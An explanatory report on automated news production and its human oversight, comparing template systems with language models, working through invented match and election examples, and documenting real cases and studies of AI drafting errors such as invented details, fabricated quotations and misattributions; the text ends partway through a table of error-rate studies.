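# Human oversight of automated news: incomplete data, unexpected events and the limits of full automation

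## What automated news is and how much people still do

Automated news is news text, audio or video that a program produces, whether or not a person checks each item before publication. Typical examples are match reports, notes on a company's quarterly profit and local weather stories. Some researchers define it more narrowly. *On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2016 definition by Andreas Graefe, under which software must "automatically generate news stories without human intervention". That definition would exclude articles that a program drafts and an editor approves, and much of what newsrooms now do with these programs.

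Two kinds of program write automated news. The older kind uses templates, which are texts that people write in advance with gaps for the program to fill according to rules. The program fills the gaps with structured data, meaning information in fixed, labelled fields that a program can read, such as a table of match results. Neil Thurman, who researches computational journalism at LMU Munich, called the method "a sort of a glorified mail merge" in an interview for Fanta's *Putting Europe’s Robots on the Map* (2017).

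The newer family consists of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that generate new text from an instruction and any material the user supplies. They don't need labelled fields and can work from a press release or the transcript of a council meeting. When a template system produces a false story, the cause is usually a false value or a bad rule, because the system can only combine sentences written by a person with values from the data. A language model, however, can invent content that nothing in its source material supports, which many people call hallucination.

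### Four ways to divide the work

Either kind of program can run under four arrangements, which differ in when, if ever, a person looks at the item.

- Assisted writing: a journalist writes the story and hands part of the job to a program, such as transcribing an interview or suggesting a headline.
- Review before publication: a program produces the draft, and a person reads and approves that individual item before it appears.
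- Monitored publication: a program publishes directly, while people watch the output and the incoming data and correct mistakes afterwards.
- Unmonitored publication: a program publishes and nobody watches.

Full automation includes both monitored and unmonitored publication, because in both cases nobody sees the item before it is published. In practice, the two differ greatly. Lisa Gibbs of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, told Fanta that somebody has to constantly manage the data behind its company reports, because companies merge and change their names. Unmonitored publication is hard to identify from outside. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found an outlet called the Argonaut. Their detection software labelled every article it ran as AI-generated. The articles carried the names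 of reporters who appear not to exist, and the researchers could find no details of any staff. Somebody may read the articles before or after publication, but nothing on the site shows this.

### From templates to language models

The technique is older than its use in news. Thurman told Fanta that the software that news agencies were using in 2017 had been feasible in the 1990s. Publishers were slow to try it, partly because they lacked money. Paul Maidment, a former editor-in-chief of the business site Forbes.com, recalled "very clunky" experiments there that ended when they lost their budget in the 2008 crisis.

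*News Automation* (Lindén, Tuulonen and colleagues, 2019), a guide for the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, dates the new era of automated news to 2009, when a system called Stats Monkey came out of Northwestern University in the United States and became the company Narrative Science. According to *Mapping Automation in Journalism Studies 2010–2019* (Siitonen, Laajalahti and Venäläinen, 2023), Narrative Science and its competitor Automated Insights soon showed that programs could write about weather, sport, finance or anything else with well-structured data. During the 2010s AP went from about 300 company earnings stories a quarter to 4,400. The Washington Post ran a Twitter bot for scores and medal counts at the 2016 Olympics, and Guardian Australia later published a program's article on political donations. Yet in March 2019 Lindén and colleagues thought the field was "more or less in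 the same spot as three years ago".

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, individual journalists could automate a story with only a browser. Template systems need a data feed, developers and a budget, so management has to decide to build them. In *AI Adoption by UK Journalists and their Newsrooms*, Thurman, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Fletcher (2025) found no significant link between a journalist's type of contract and how often they used AI, after controlling for age and gender, so freelancers did not use it significantly less than staff. In some newsrooms, according to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, journalists use tools like ChatGPT with no formal policy or oversight. This makes automated news harder to count, because an editor may not know which articles began as a chatbot's draft, whereas an agency knows how many template stories it sent out.

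### What the surveys found up to 2019

Fanta, a former news agency reporter, asked news agencies whether and how they automated text. Fifteen replied, 14 in Europe plus AP. He interviewed five by telephone and got answers from the other ten at least partly by email. Another eight never replied. Nine of the 15 were using automated text and two were preparing to. Lusa of Portugal had tried it for the 2015 election and stopped, and the Czech, Spanish and Italian agencies reported none. But the Washington bureau of Efe, the Spanish agency, was using a program that a correspondent had written himself for stories on US unemployment and oil supply, so surveys of this kind can miss some automation.

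Most of the automation Fanta found was simple. Eight of the nine agencies filled templates from tables. The exception was the Dutch agency ANP, which had a tool that rewrote journalists' stories in plainer language for children. Seven agencies used automation for finance, sport or both, and only two had programs that compared new figures with historical ones.

At least five of the nine agencies published some automated items that nobody had checked first. Reuters, one of the five, was sending out 950 alerts and 400 stories a day this way. Editors told Fanta that automation would lose much of its value if each story had to wait for review. He relied on the agencies' own descriptions and did not examine the stories themselves. News agencies also care more about speed and breadth than a local paper does, so the proportion can't be assumed to hold for the rest of the press.

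There is little data on newspapers from that period. The WAN-IFRA guide consists mostly of case studies, from Swedish local news to the Chinese agency Xinhua, and Lindén and colleagues admit that an overall picture is hard to obtain. They give one adoption rate, from a 2017 survey by the German newspaper publishers' association, which found that 7% of publishers had experimented with automation and another 20% planned to. Their advice still points towards full automation, since they recommend that publishers write texts and algorithms well enough for the results to go out without human editing.

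Nobody can give a reliable adoption rate for the decade in which automated news took hold, largely because academic researchers published so few surveys. Siitonen and colleagues searched databases for peer-reviewed work in English on automation in journalists' own work, published between 2010 and 2019, and kept 62 publications. Only two were surveys. Sixteen were case studies, nine tested prototypes or pilot projects, and thirteen contained no empirical data.

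### How much news programs write now

The best recent measurement of AI use in newspapers comes from the United States. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025, and ran each through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, about 9% in all.

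The 9% figure depends on Pangram, a detector made by a company that employs some of the researchers. The checks they report are reassuring, though. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT existed, and a competing detector agreed with it on 88% of a test set of 1,000 news articles. A more serious limit is that Pangram detects the style of language models, so it probably misses much of the older kind of automated news, which uses templates written by people. If so, the true share of machine-produced articles is above 9%. On the other hand, an article classed as "mixed" may contain only one paragraph that a reporter asked a chatbot to polish.

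Rates also varied widely around the average. Papers with a circulation above 100,000 had a rate of 1.7%, against 9.3% for smaller ones. By topic, weather articles had the highest rate, at 27.7%, while those on war and conflict had a rate of 4.3%. For articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, the rate was 31%. Rates may be quite different elsewhere. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) applied its own classifier to 300 Turkish news items from each year between 2023 and 2026 and estimated that a language model had rewritten or revised about 2.5% of them. With an estimate that low, a small error rate in the classifier could account for much of the result.

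Newspaper figures from the summer of 2025 are already becoming outdated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by about eight percentage points a year. The Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* gives a much lower figure, one page in ten, from a random sample of 10,000 in July 2026. Pew counted pages that AI had written or substantially edited and, according to Visokay and colleagues, did not adjust for detector errors as they did. Pew's sample, which they describe as English-only, should, if anything, have given a higher figure, because they found more AI text on English pages than on others. Neither figure is specific to news, but both teams found a steep rise, and if newspapers have followed it even partly, 9% is now too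 low.

### How much of it a person reads first

A detector works on the finished article, so it cannot show whether an editor read the draft. Russell and colleagues checked by hand 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one invented claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. This is indirect evidence that many of the AI-labelled articles were checked badly or not at all.

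*Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 448 newsrooms in 86 countries in March and April 2026. About 380 of them described how far they had integrated AI into each part of their daily production. For transcription and translation, 10% chose the highest level, "fully agentic", which means the program does the task by itself. For every other kind of work, 4% or fewer chose that level.

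This survey is the closest thing to a current measure of full automation, but it is a rough one. An editor may still read what an agent has drafted, and a newsroom with an old template system may not think of it as an agent. The survey also counts newsrooms rather than articles, so a newsroom that publishes thousands of unchecked results a week counts the same as one that publishes none. Further automation is likely in any case. WAN-IFRA's *AI at work* (2026) describes experiments at the European publisher Mediahuis with agents that draft, edit and fact-check stories.

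Individual journalists mostly report using AI to assist their work. Thurman and colleagues surveyed 1,004 journalists in Britain between August and November 2024. They found that 56% used AI at least weekly, most often for transcription, but only 10% had it write first drafts at least monthly. About 94% had never used it to produce articles from data templates, but outlets could still publish many such articles because a few people can run a system that writes thousands. 44% said their main outlet had rules on human oversight, though this doesn't show how often people follow them.

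Large organisations describe stricter practices. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, report that human review is mandatory at the BBC and that Reuters journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication. The Reuters claim appears to conflict with the 1,350 unchecked items a day that Fanta recorded. Reuters may have changed its practice since 2017, but it seems more plausible that "AI-generated" refers only to the output of language models and excludes the older financial alerts, since human review would delay alerts that are meant to be fast.

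Automated text is common, but full automation, in a particular sense of the term, is rare at established newsrooms. Automated text is limited to a few kinds of story, chiefly financial results, sport and other subjects with regular figures, though the number of items can be enormous. These stories suit a program because their data usually arrive complete and one event is much like the next. Problems arise when the data are fuzzy, meaning incomplete, late, inconsistent between sources, changing in format or ambiguous in meaning. They also arise when an event is unexpected, meaning of a kind that the system's designers did not provide for. For example, if a referee lets an offside goal stand, a program with no field for the dispute reports an ordinary goal.

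## How templates and rules turn data into a story

A template system's account of a match depends on the data fields it receives and on rules that people wrote before the match began. In *Automated Content Production*, the media researcher Diakopoulos (2019) describes three stages that many of these systems share. Document planning selects the facts and puts them in order. Microplanning determines which sentence to use for each fact, whether to join two sentences, and what to call a player on second mention. Realisation then applies the grammar, so that verbs agree with their subjects and plurals are correct.

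Automated news systems differ in how much of a story's planning they leave to the program. In some, a journalist plans most of the story in advance by writing one long template, and the program only fills gaps and chooses between alternative passages. Others assemble a different story each time from a stock of single sentences. Long templates read better, but they can't give prominence to a fact that the journalist didn't expect to matter.

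### A worked example

This illustration uses an invented match and invented rules. The program receives the following record.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Home team | Northbridge |
| Away team | Easton |
| Final score | 3–2 |
| Goals (minute) | Easton: Okafor (12), Lind (31). Northbridge: Hale (58, 77), Moreno (89) |
| League positions before the match | Northbridge 14, Easton 2 |
| Attendance | 412 |

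The people who set up the system have written six if-then rules for document planning. Each rule adds a fact to the story plan and gives it a score.

- If the winner trailed by two or more goals, add "comeback" (9).
- If a player scored three or more goals, add "hat-trick" (8).
- If the goal that put the winner ahead for good came in the 85th minute or later, add "late winner" (7).
- If the winner stood ten or more places below the loser, add "upset" (6).
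- If a player scored exactly two goals, add "two goals" (4).
- If the record has an attendance figure, add "attendance" (1).

The program keeps every fact that scores 4 or more and starts with the highest. Northbridge were 2–0 down after Lind's goal but won, so the comeback rule applies. Nobody scored three goals. Moreno's goal in the 89th minute turned 2–2 into 3–2, which makes it a late winner. The teams were 12 places apart in the table (14 minus 2), so the result is an upset. Hale scored two goals. The attendance scores below 4, so the program leaves it out.

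In microplanning, the program finds a sentence for each remaining fact. For a comeback, the template is "{winner} came from {deficit} {goal} down to beat {loser} {score}". For a late winner there are two versions, "{scorer} scored the winner" and "{scorer} settled the match", and the program picks one at random so that a page of reports is less repetitive. Because the first sentence has already named Northbridge, a further rule substitutes "the home side" when the team next comes up. Realisation turns 2 into "two", makes "goal" plural and writes 89 as "89th". The finished report is:

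> Northbridge came from two goals down to beat Easton 3–2. Moreno scored the winner in the 89th minute. The home side had started the day 12 places below their opponents. Hale scored twice.

The report is accurate but a bit clumsy. A reporter would probably mention Hale's goals before Moreno's, since they came first. The developers could add a rule that lists goals in the order they were scored, but the facts would then no longer be strictly in order of importance, and somebody would have to decide which order takes priority.

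Every number in these rules is an editorial decision. If "upset" scored 10, the story would open with the league table. If the winner is nine places below the loser, the story doesn't mention an upset. Telling the story from the winner's point of view is also an editorial decision, since readers in Easton might prefer a story about a lead thrown away. Diakopoulos reports that the Norwegian News Agency considered sending out different versions of its automated football stories depending on which team local readers support.

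### What counts as a large lead

Real systems need many more of these decisions. The Los Angeles Times's Quakebot program writes about earthquakes from US government data. According to Diakopoulos, a city editor simply declared that it should cover every quake of magnitude 3.0 or above in the Los Angeles area, and some critics think it now writes too many stories about small ones.

*Computational Campaign Coverage* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2017) gives the best account of how people arrive at such rules. In it, Andreas Graefe describes the work he led at PollyVote, a research project that combines polls, betting markets and other forecasts of US presidential elections. In 2016 PollyVote's researchers and the German company AX Semantics built a system that published 21,928 articles in English and German between April and November, without anyone checking them first. The system held more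 than 150 sentences, most in three variants, and 442 rules connecting the data to the text.

Some of the rules were simple arithmetic. The program called a lead in a poll statistically significant if the two candidates' ranges, after allowing for the margin of error, did not overlap. With a margin of three points, for example, a 48–44 lead is not significant, because the ranges 45–51 and 41–47 overlap. Describing the size of a lead was harder. Graefe's team found no accepted definition of a "large" lead, so they analysed how newspapers report polls and surveyed experts. They lacked the resources to do this for every decision, so they used their own judgement to make up many other rules as they went along.

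Even a carefully researched threshold could mislead. A week before the election, a four-point lead for Hillary Clinton was normal, while a four-point lead for Donald Trump would have been big news. With a rule based only on the size of the lead, the system would describe both in the same words. The team could have fixed this case by adding a rule that compared each lead with the candidate's recent average. But while articles about a single poll were easy to automate, each added comparison with earlier polls or past elections made the system harder to manage and new errors more likely.

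### How Valtteri ranked ten million facts

A journalist can plan a match report in advance because a match can go only so many ways. Planning reports on an election with thousands of local contests is harder. Researchers at the University of Helsinki and their colleagues built a program called Valtteri for Finland's municipal elections of April 2017, in which 33,316 candidates stood. Readers chose a place, and a party or candidate if they wished, and the program wrote a story about their choice in Finnish, Swedish or English. There were more than 725,000 possible stories in each language. Journalists wrote about 100 short templates each for Finnish and English and 70 for Swedish, and the program selected which of some ten million facts to include.

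Leppänen, Munezero and colleagues (2017), in *Finding and Expressing News From Structured Data*, give the method in full. Each fact receives a score:

newsworthiness = outlierness × interestingness × personal interest

Outlierness measures how unusual a figure is among comparable figures, such as the other parties' results in the same town. The program divides the figure's distance from the median by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the figures. It then divides the result by the fourth root of the number of figures, because large sets contain more extreme values than small ones. All figures inside the middle half get the same low score.

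Suppose 16 parties stood in a town. The median change in vote share was zero, the middle half of the changes lay between −1 and +1 points, and one party gained 6 points. Dividing that party's distance from the median, 6, by the range of 2 gives 3. Dividing again by the fourth root of 16, which is 2, gives an outlierness of 1.5. A party that gained 2 points would score only 0.5.

Interestingness comes from weights that people set by hand. A fact about a municipality has a weight of 1.0, one about the whole country 0.7, and one about an electoral district or polling station 0.5. Other weights depend on the type of figure, so seats count for more than raw vote totals because they reflect a party's power. With the place weight alone, the 6-point gain scores 1.5 in a town but would score 0.75 at a polling station. The researchers chose the place weights by trial and error. The election data don't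 determine these weights, and another newsroom could reasonably have chosen differently. Personal interest depends on what the reader selects, and facts outside that selection score zero.

The ranking also shapes the story. In *Data-Driven News Generation for Automated Journalism*, Leppänen, Munezero and colleagues (2017) explain that the highest-scoring fact opens the first paragraph, and facts about the same party and place follow in order of score. The paragraph ends after five facts, or sooner if the next fact scores less than 20% of the story's highest score. The next paragraph starts with another high-scoring fact, preferably about a different party or place. *Recycling a genre for news automation* (2020), by members of the same project, includes a story about Padasjoki, a small municipality that a human reporter would hardly write a separate article about. The story opens with the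 Green Party, which had gained four seats, the largest increase there.

Conditions attached to each template keep most sentences true. For instance, the program may use "secured a majority of the seats" only where a party has more than 50% of them. But a rule can allow a misleading sentence even when the data are correct. Leppänen and colleagues point out that "got the most votes" is technically true of a party that tied for first place, although readers will assume there was one winner. Joining sentences can also mislead readers. In one article, Valtteri put a party's 17.5% share of the vote in the new election into the same sentence as its 3,077 seats "in the previous council", and a reader could easily take both figures as old.

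### What readers thought of the results

Melin, Bäck and colleagues (2018), in *No landslide for the human journalist*, asked 152 people to rate articles written by Valtteri and by journalists. Each person read six computer-written articles chosen by the researchers, four more they chose themselves, and four by journalists. On a five-point scale covering credibility, liking, quality and representativeness, Valtteri averaged 2.9 and the journalists 4.0. Valtteri scored highest on credibility, at 3.6. Participants mistook 21% of the computer-written articles for human work and 10% of the human-written articles for computer work. Diakopoulos summarises their comments, which included complaints that the articles were boring and repetitive and contained grammatical mistakes.

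These scores probably understate what templates can do, because Valtteri built its stories from single sentences and had to inflect Finnish nouns, which have 15 cases. Whole-story templates avoid much of that difficulty. Still, people seem to find automated data stories harder to understand in other settings. *Audience reception of news articles made with various levels of automation* (2024) compared articles with the same data, angle and location, and found that readers understood manually written ones better than automated ones, even when a person had edited the automated text. Overall liking did not differ significantly. In October 2024 City St George's, a London university, announced a study that attributes the difficulty to too many numbers and worse word choice. Its automated articles came from the British agency RADAR, and sub-editors had worked on them before publication.

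### What rules are good at

A program that calculates a percentage correctly once will do so every time, whether it is covering the first match of the season or the five-hundredth. Lisa Gibbs of AP told Diakopoulos that automated earnings reports contained fewer errors than those journalists used to write, because software doesn't make typing or arithmetic mistakes. Tow Center's *Limitations*, a chapter of Graefe's 2016 guide to automated journalism, also reports fewer errors in AP's automated earnings stories than in the manual ones. Both statements rest on AP's own assessment, but the part about arithmetic is hard to doubt. The part about typing is easier to doubt, since Graefe wrote in The Conversation that PollyVote's automated articles often had typos or missing words, presumably because people had made mistakes when writing the sentences or the rules for combining them.

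Correcting a reporter's mistake fixes one article, whereas correcting a rule fixes every article the program writes from then on, though not those already published. The PollyVote team repaired the system whenever they or their visitors noticed a mistake, but left the old texts as they were. A bad rule also repeats its error until somebody notices. PollyVote's developers had tried to use the same sentences for many types of story, which put the same mistakes into several of them.

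Developers can usually trace an error to its source, given time. Valtteri's design lets them log each step and see which weight brought a fact into the story. PollyVote's team found this harder than expected because the fault could lie in the raw data, the transfer between the two partners or the rules, and different people looked after each. The ability to trace errors was still a main reason for choosing templates over neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. Leppänen and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could guarantee that a text produced by neural networks was correct, and that 99% accuracy was unacceptable in news.

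Adding a language takes little work, since the rules for choosing facts stay the same. Adding English to Valtteri mostly meant translating the templates. The ranking method can also be used for other subjects. The researchers later adapted Valtteri to crime statistics. In *A Baseline Document Planning Method for Automated Journalism*, Leppänen and Toivonen (2021) proposed a way to choose and order facts for statistical data on almost any topic.

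### What happened and why it happened

In the invented match, the program can report that Easton lost a two-goal lead, but it has no information about the reason. Suppose their goalkeeper was injured at half-time and a defender took over in goal. If the record has a field for substitutions, the program can report the change. To write that Easton lost because of the change, it would need a rule connecting the two. With that rule, it would give the same explanation for every match in which a goalkeeper went off and the team lost, whatever the real cause.

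A program can report a cause that somebody has entered in the data, such as "waterlogged pitch" for a postponed match, but working out an unrecorded cause is harder. Statistical methods don't solve this problem. According to the Tow Center chapter, a correlation cannot establish what caused what, and a person still has to judge whether the correlation means anything. Diakopoulos says that programs with good data can handle who, what, where and when, but struggle with why and how.

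Journalists who tried the software quickly ran into these limits. For *When Reporters get Hands-on with Robo-writing*, Thurman, Doerr and Kunert (2017) held workshops in London in May 2016 for ten journalists from the BBC, CNN, Thomson Reuters, Trinity Mirror and The Sun. Only one had experimented with such software before. In sessions of about two and a half hours, the journalists built their own templates from data on employment, crime or Premier League football. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and then interviewed them.

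The journalists' main objection was that the story often wasn't in the data. A CNN sports journalist cited West Ham's match against Manchester United that month, which was preceded by a riot and was West Ham's last game at Upton Park after 112 years. He thought a feed of events on the pitch might hold "10 per cent of the story". A Reuters journalist said similarly that a feed can report that the European Central Bank hasn't changed interest rates, but it can't convey how the bank's president answers questions about them.

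Two of the journalists also noticed that the monthly totals could mislead. The police figures showed 58,175 crimes in London in February 2016, down from 60,269 in January, and a simple template would report a fall. But February had 29 days and January had 31, and the daily average had risen from about 1,944 crimes to 2,006. Both journalists wanted to make further enquiries, and the crime reporter from The Sun suspected that leaving out the daily average might be a way of manipulating the figures.

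A developer could prevent this mistake with one line of code that divides each total by the number of days, but somebody has to think of it first. Until then, the program will write a fluent and arithmetically correct story about falling crime, and nothing in the output will show that a rule is missing. The same problem arises when a field is empty or a match is unlike any the designers had in mind. A BBC journalist found it limiting that you can't explain or question the numbers "because you wrote it all before the numbers came out". The data journalist from Trinity Mirror was more hopeful. He thought templates could cover many outcomes with enough development, although he expected the work to be "very, very complicated".

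Ten volunteers from London who spent an afternoon with one company's product can't represent the profession. Some of their complaints were also about taste or unfamiliar software. One BBC reporter said he hated computer programming and had been extremely bored. AX Semantics told the researchers that its own software could add background from a separate database and flag missing information or values beyond set thresholds. But the crime figures were complete and looked normal, so neither check would have caught the problem.

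Several of the journalists still saw a use for the software, especially for supplying the first plain facts or pointing reporters towards a story. One mentioned a data feed showing that Leicester City could win with only 30% of possession, which made him want to find out how. Software does both at Klackspark, a Swedish local football site whose publisher spoke to Diakopoulos. It publishes short match reports and alerts reporters to unusual results. When a girl scored ten goals in one game, a reporter called her, and the resulting article was among the site's most read that week.

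## How language models write news from documents and data, and the errors they make

A language model can write a match report without programmed rules about football. An editor gives it the source material and an instruction, such as "write 200 words on this match". The model then produces the report one word or part of a word at a time, calculating at each step which piece is likely to come next given the instruction, the material and the text so far. These calculations reflect patterns in its training text. A sentence that sounds right for a match report usually fits the facts of the match too, but the method does not guarantee this.

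The main advantage of language models is that they can write from many kinds of source, including social media posts, untidy tables, press releases and transcripts. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) gave models records about weather, ice hockey, mobile phones, health statistics and general knowledge, in three file formats. Some of the models wrote about all five subjects without special training in turning data into text. A developer using templates would have had to write a new set for each subject.

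Errors are harder to repair in a language model than in a template system because there is no rule to fix. An editor can correct the draft, reword the instruction or switch to another model. The same model may also produce a different draft from the same instruction and data. For the Columbia Journalism Review article *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), the journalist Hilke Schellmann and her team ran each request five times because chatbots often answer the same request slightly differently.

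Developers can train a model further, but the effects are hard to predict. Song and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on about 40,000 examples of data paired with text written by people. This halved its errors in descriptions of general facts, from 0.74 to 0.37 per text, but increased its errors in weather reports from 6.10 to 16.66.

### Five kinds of error

In the invented match from the previous section, Northbridge won 3–2 after trailing by two goals. Suppose the model also receives a short note from the losing club, Easton. According to the note, the coach was unhappy with the defending after half-time, and the goalkeeper will be out injured for six weeks. The model's report could go wrong in at least five ways.

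| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented content | "Moreno headed in the winner." Neither source describes the goal. |
| Paraphrase turned into a quotation | "We defended badly after half-time," the coach said. The note gives his view but not his words. |
| Misread source | "Northbridge's goalkeeper will miss six weeks." The injured player is Easton's. |
| Wrong weight | The report opens with the crowd of 412 and mentions the comeback in the last line. |
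| Omission | The report leaves out the injury. |

A template system can also leave out an injury or open the story with the crowd, but it can't mention a header unless somebody has written one into a template.

### Invented content

*LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting errors in language models' output, gives a clear example of invention. The source, a news article about an airport ramp agent, gave the time he started work and the time his shift was due to end. In its summary, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, added that he had been working overtime, that he was reportedly exhausted and that Alaska Airlines was investigating the cause of the error. All three details are common in stories about mistakes at work, so a reader has no reason to doubt them.

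This can also happen with structured data. In another example from the same paper, a restaurant's record had the value "False" for both outdoor seating and a romantic atmosphere, but a slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote that the restaurant had outdoor seating and a "romantic and classy ambiance". A template with a condition on each field would have left both out. These models are much smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, and larger models make such mistakes less often.

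How much a model invents may depend on the subject. A journalist at Local News Matters (2026), a news site in the San Francisco Bay Area, tried using AI to write short news items. Drafts about sport and community events mostly needed hype and stock phrases removed. In drafts about politics and court cases, the AI often added false context, made up narrative details or misunderstood legal terms. This was one person's trial, but the pattern makes sense, because a notice of a charity run contains nearly everything the item needs. A court story usually needs background, and the model may invent it if the source doesn't supply any.

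Some of the facts that language models add to their sources are true. The judge in *LEMON*, itself a language model, flagged a correct explanation of DNA replication because the source passage didn't contain it. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) found similar cases in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, an audit of 41,331 AI summaries of political news. One summary correctly called the Sensex and Nifty stock indices Indian, although the article hadn't mentioned it. Many editors would welcome that addition, but true and false additions look the same on the page, and checking the source doesn't show which is which. Additions can also be out of date, because a model's background knowledge stops at the end of its training.

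### Summaries that become quotations

On 14 April 2026 the New York Times published an article by its Canada bureau chief about the prime minister, Mark Carney. His Liberal Party had just secured a parliamentary majority through by-elections and five members who had joined from other parties. The article quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as calling politicians who switched sides "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the article placed the remark in a speech in March, and that the quotation also ran in print, on page A7.

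Poilievre had not made the remark. The Times corrected the article on 1 May and added an editors' note, part of which appears in CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). In the note, the Times described the remark as "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" that an AI tool had rendered as a quotation, and added that the reporter should have checked it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a longer extract on his blog and dated it to 10 May. In that extract, the Times explains that the article now quotes an April speech in which Poilievre did not use the word "turncoats". A reader seems to have caught the error before any editor did. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a repost of an article by Michelle Cyca in the Canadian magazine The Walrus, traces the discovery to a reply on the social network Bluesky the day after publication.

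The summary was close to Poilievre's view. On the evening of the by-elections, he wrote on X that the Liberals owed their majority to deals with "politicians who betrayed the people who voted for them", according to BNN Bloomberg's *High stakes byelections underway with Liberals closing in on majority* (2026). "Turncoats" reasonably summarizes that. An editor who asked only whether the remark sounded like Poilievre would have let it through. Somebody had to look for the words in a recording or transcript of the speech to catch the error. The Times has not published the reporter's request to the tool, so outsiders can't tell whether she asked for a summary or for quotations.

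This case is well documented, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list for the trade publication Press Gazette, includes it among many other AI mishaps, several of which involve fake freelance writers rather than errors in a text. The survey of American newspapers by Russell and colleagues gives a rough indication, because they ran long quotations through the same detector they had used for whole articles. In 24% of the articles flagged for AI use, at least one quotation also looked AI-generated, against 3.4% of the articles classed as human-written. Some of those quotations are probably genuine, in that a company wrote its press release with a chatbot and the executive approved the words. Most of the flagged articles seem to have combined AI-written text with quotations from people.

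### Misread sources

In October 2024 the local news site Hoodline San Jose published a story whose headline began "San Mateo County DA charged with murder", according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024). The office of Stephen Wagstaffe, the district attorney of the California county, was prosecuting the murder case, and he had no other connection to the crime.

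Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* explains how this probably happened. The district attorney's office had posted about the case on X, where the account name appears directly above the post. The post began with the accused man's name, so the two lines together read "San Mateo County District Attorney" followed by his name. The AI took the account name as his title and identified the defendant as the district attorney.

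A Bluesky user worked this out from the post and the article, without access to Hoodline's system. AI Incident Database's *Incident 825*, which dates the case to 8 October, names a press release as the source instead. Techdirt's version is more convincing because the Hoodline article cited the office's X account. That version also explains why the false story contained the suspect's real name and age.

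Unlike the ramp agent's exhaustion, the details in the false headline all came from the source, but the model ran two separate pieces of text together. A court database would normally list the prosecutor and the defendant in separate fields, and a template would have kept them apart. The story also contained a sign of the error, since it said that the district attorney's office had helped arrest the district attorney.

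Other mix-ups leave no such clue. McClatchy, an American newspaper group, has a tool that rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences, which the company has told journalists doesn't add, change or invent facts. According to CJR, the Sacramento Bee used it in April 2026 for an article on sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell, and one sentence conflated the experiences of different women. The reporters who reviewed the article missed the error. A McClatchy executive gave a milder description of the problem, saying it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement belonged to.

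Current tools seem to fail most often at attribution. Xia and colleagues had a person check 880 sentences from 90 of their summaries against the source articles. The reader found 163 sentences that the article contradicted or didn't fully support. Of these, 51 misattributed information, and only nine contained a claim with no basis in the article. Attribution errors typically come from compression. If one person said X and another said Y, a summary may attribute both statements to both people. One article attributed an estimate of about 200 immigration agents in Chicago to a single rights advocate. The summary attributed it to advocates and local officials, which made it look much better supported.

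A model can also leave out who made a claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked three AI tools questions about court filings, news articles and academic papers on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. In some answers, the tools stated a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact and without attribution. Whether or not the claim is true, a journalist needs to know that it came from a senator to decide how far to trust it.

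### Wrong weight and missing facts

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Xia and colleagues examined 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did in all three browsers tested, and 159 neutral articles whose summaries were all negative. The tone changed mainly because the summaries moved criticism and threats to the front and dropped qualifications and background. Invented content was a smaller cause. One MSNBC article discussed a proposal for government "dividend" payments over 20 paragraphs, with detailed arithmetic and quotations from both sides, but summaries opened with the conclusion that the payments almost certainly wouldn't happen. Summaries of another article began with a fire breaking out, although the article itself began with firefighters getting it under control.

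Across the audit, summaries removed negativity more often than they added it. About 35% of negative articles received a neutral summary, and 9% of neutral articles received a negative one. A neutral summary can also distort an article, for example by understating a serious failure. The figures are approximate because software rated the tone, and its ratings for fear matched a human reader's only 74% of the time.

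Template systems can weight facts badly too, but an editor can read weights like Valtteri's and dispute them. A language model has no comparable list of weights. The editor can ask it to put the vote before the debate, but must then check whether it did.

Omissions are the hardest errors to see because they leave no trace in the output. To measure them, Schellmann's team at CJR had four chatbots summarize transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York State. Each chatbot wrote short summaries of about 200 words and long ones of about 500. The team compared these with human-written summaries, each of which took three to four hours to write. The short AI summaries contained almost no invented content, and those from three of the four chatbots were better than the human ones. The long AI summaries contained only about half the facts in the long human ones,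 and more invented content than the short AI summaries.

That result is surprising, because a longer summary has more room for facts. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better. The result is still a reason to be careful with accuracy scores, because a model can get a perfect one by writing three safe sentences about a three-hour meeting. For this reason, Song and colleagues separately checked how much of the data each text covered, while Xia and colleagues' accuracy figure counts only what a summary contains.

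### How often the errors occur

Researchers count errors in different units, so their results can't be averaged into a single error rate for AI-written news. The most useful recent results follow.

| Study | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
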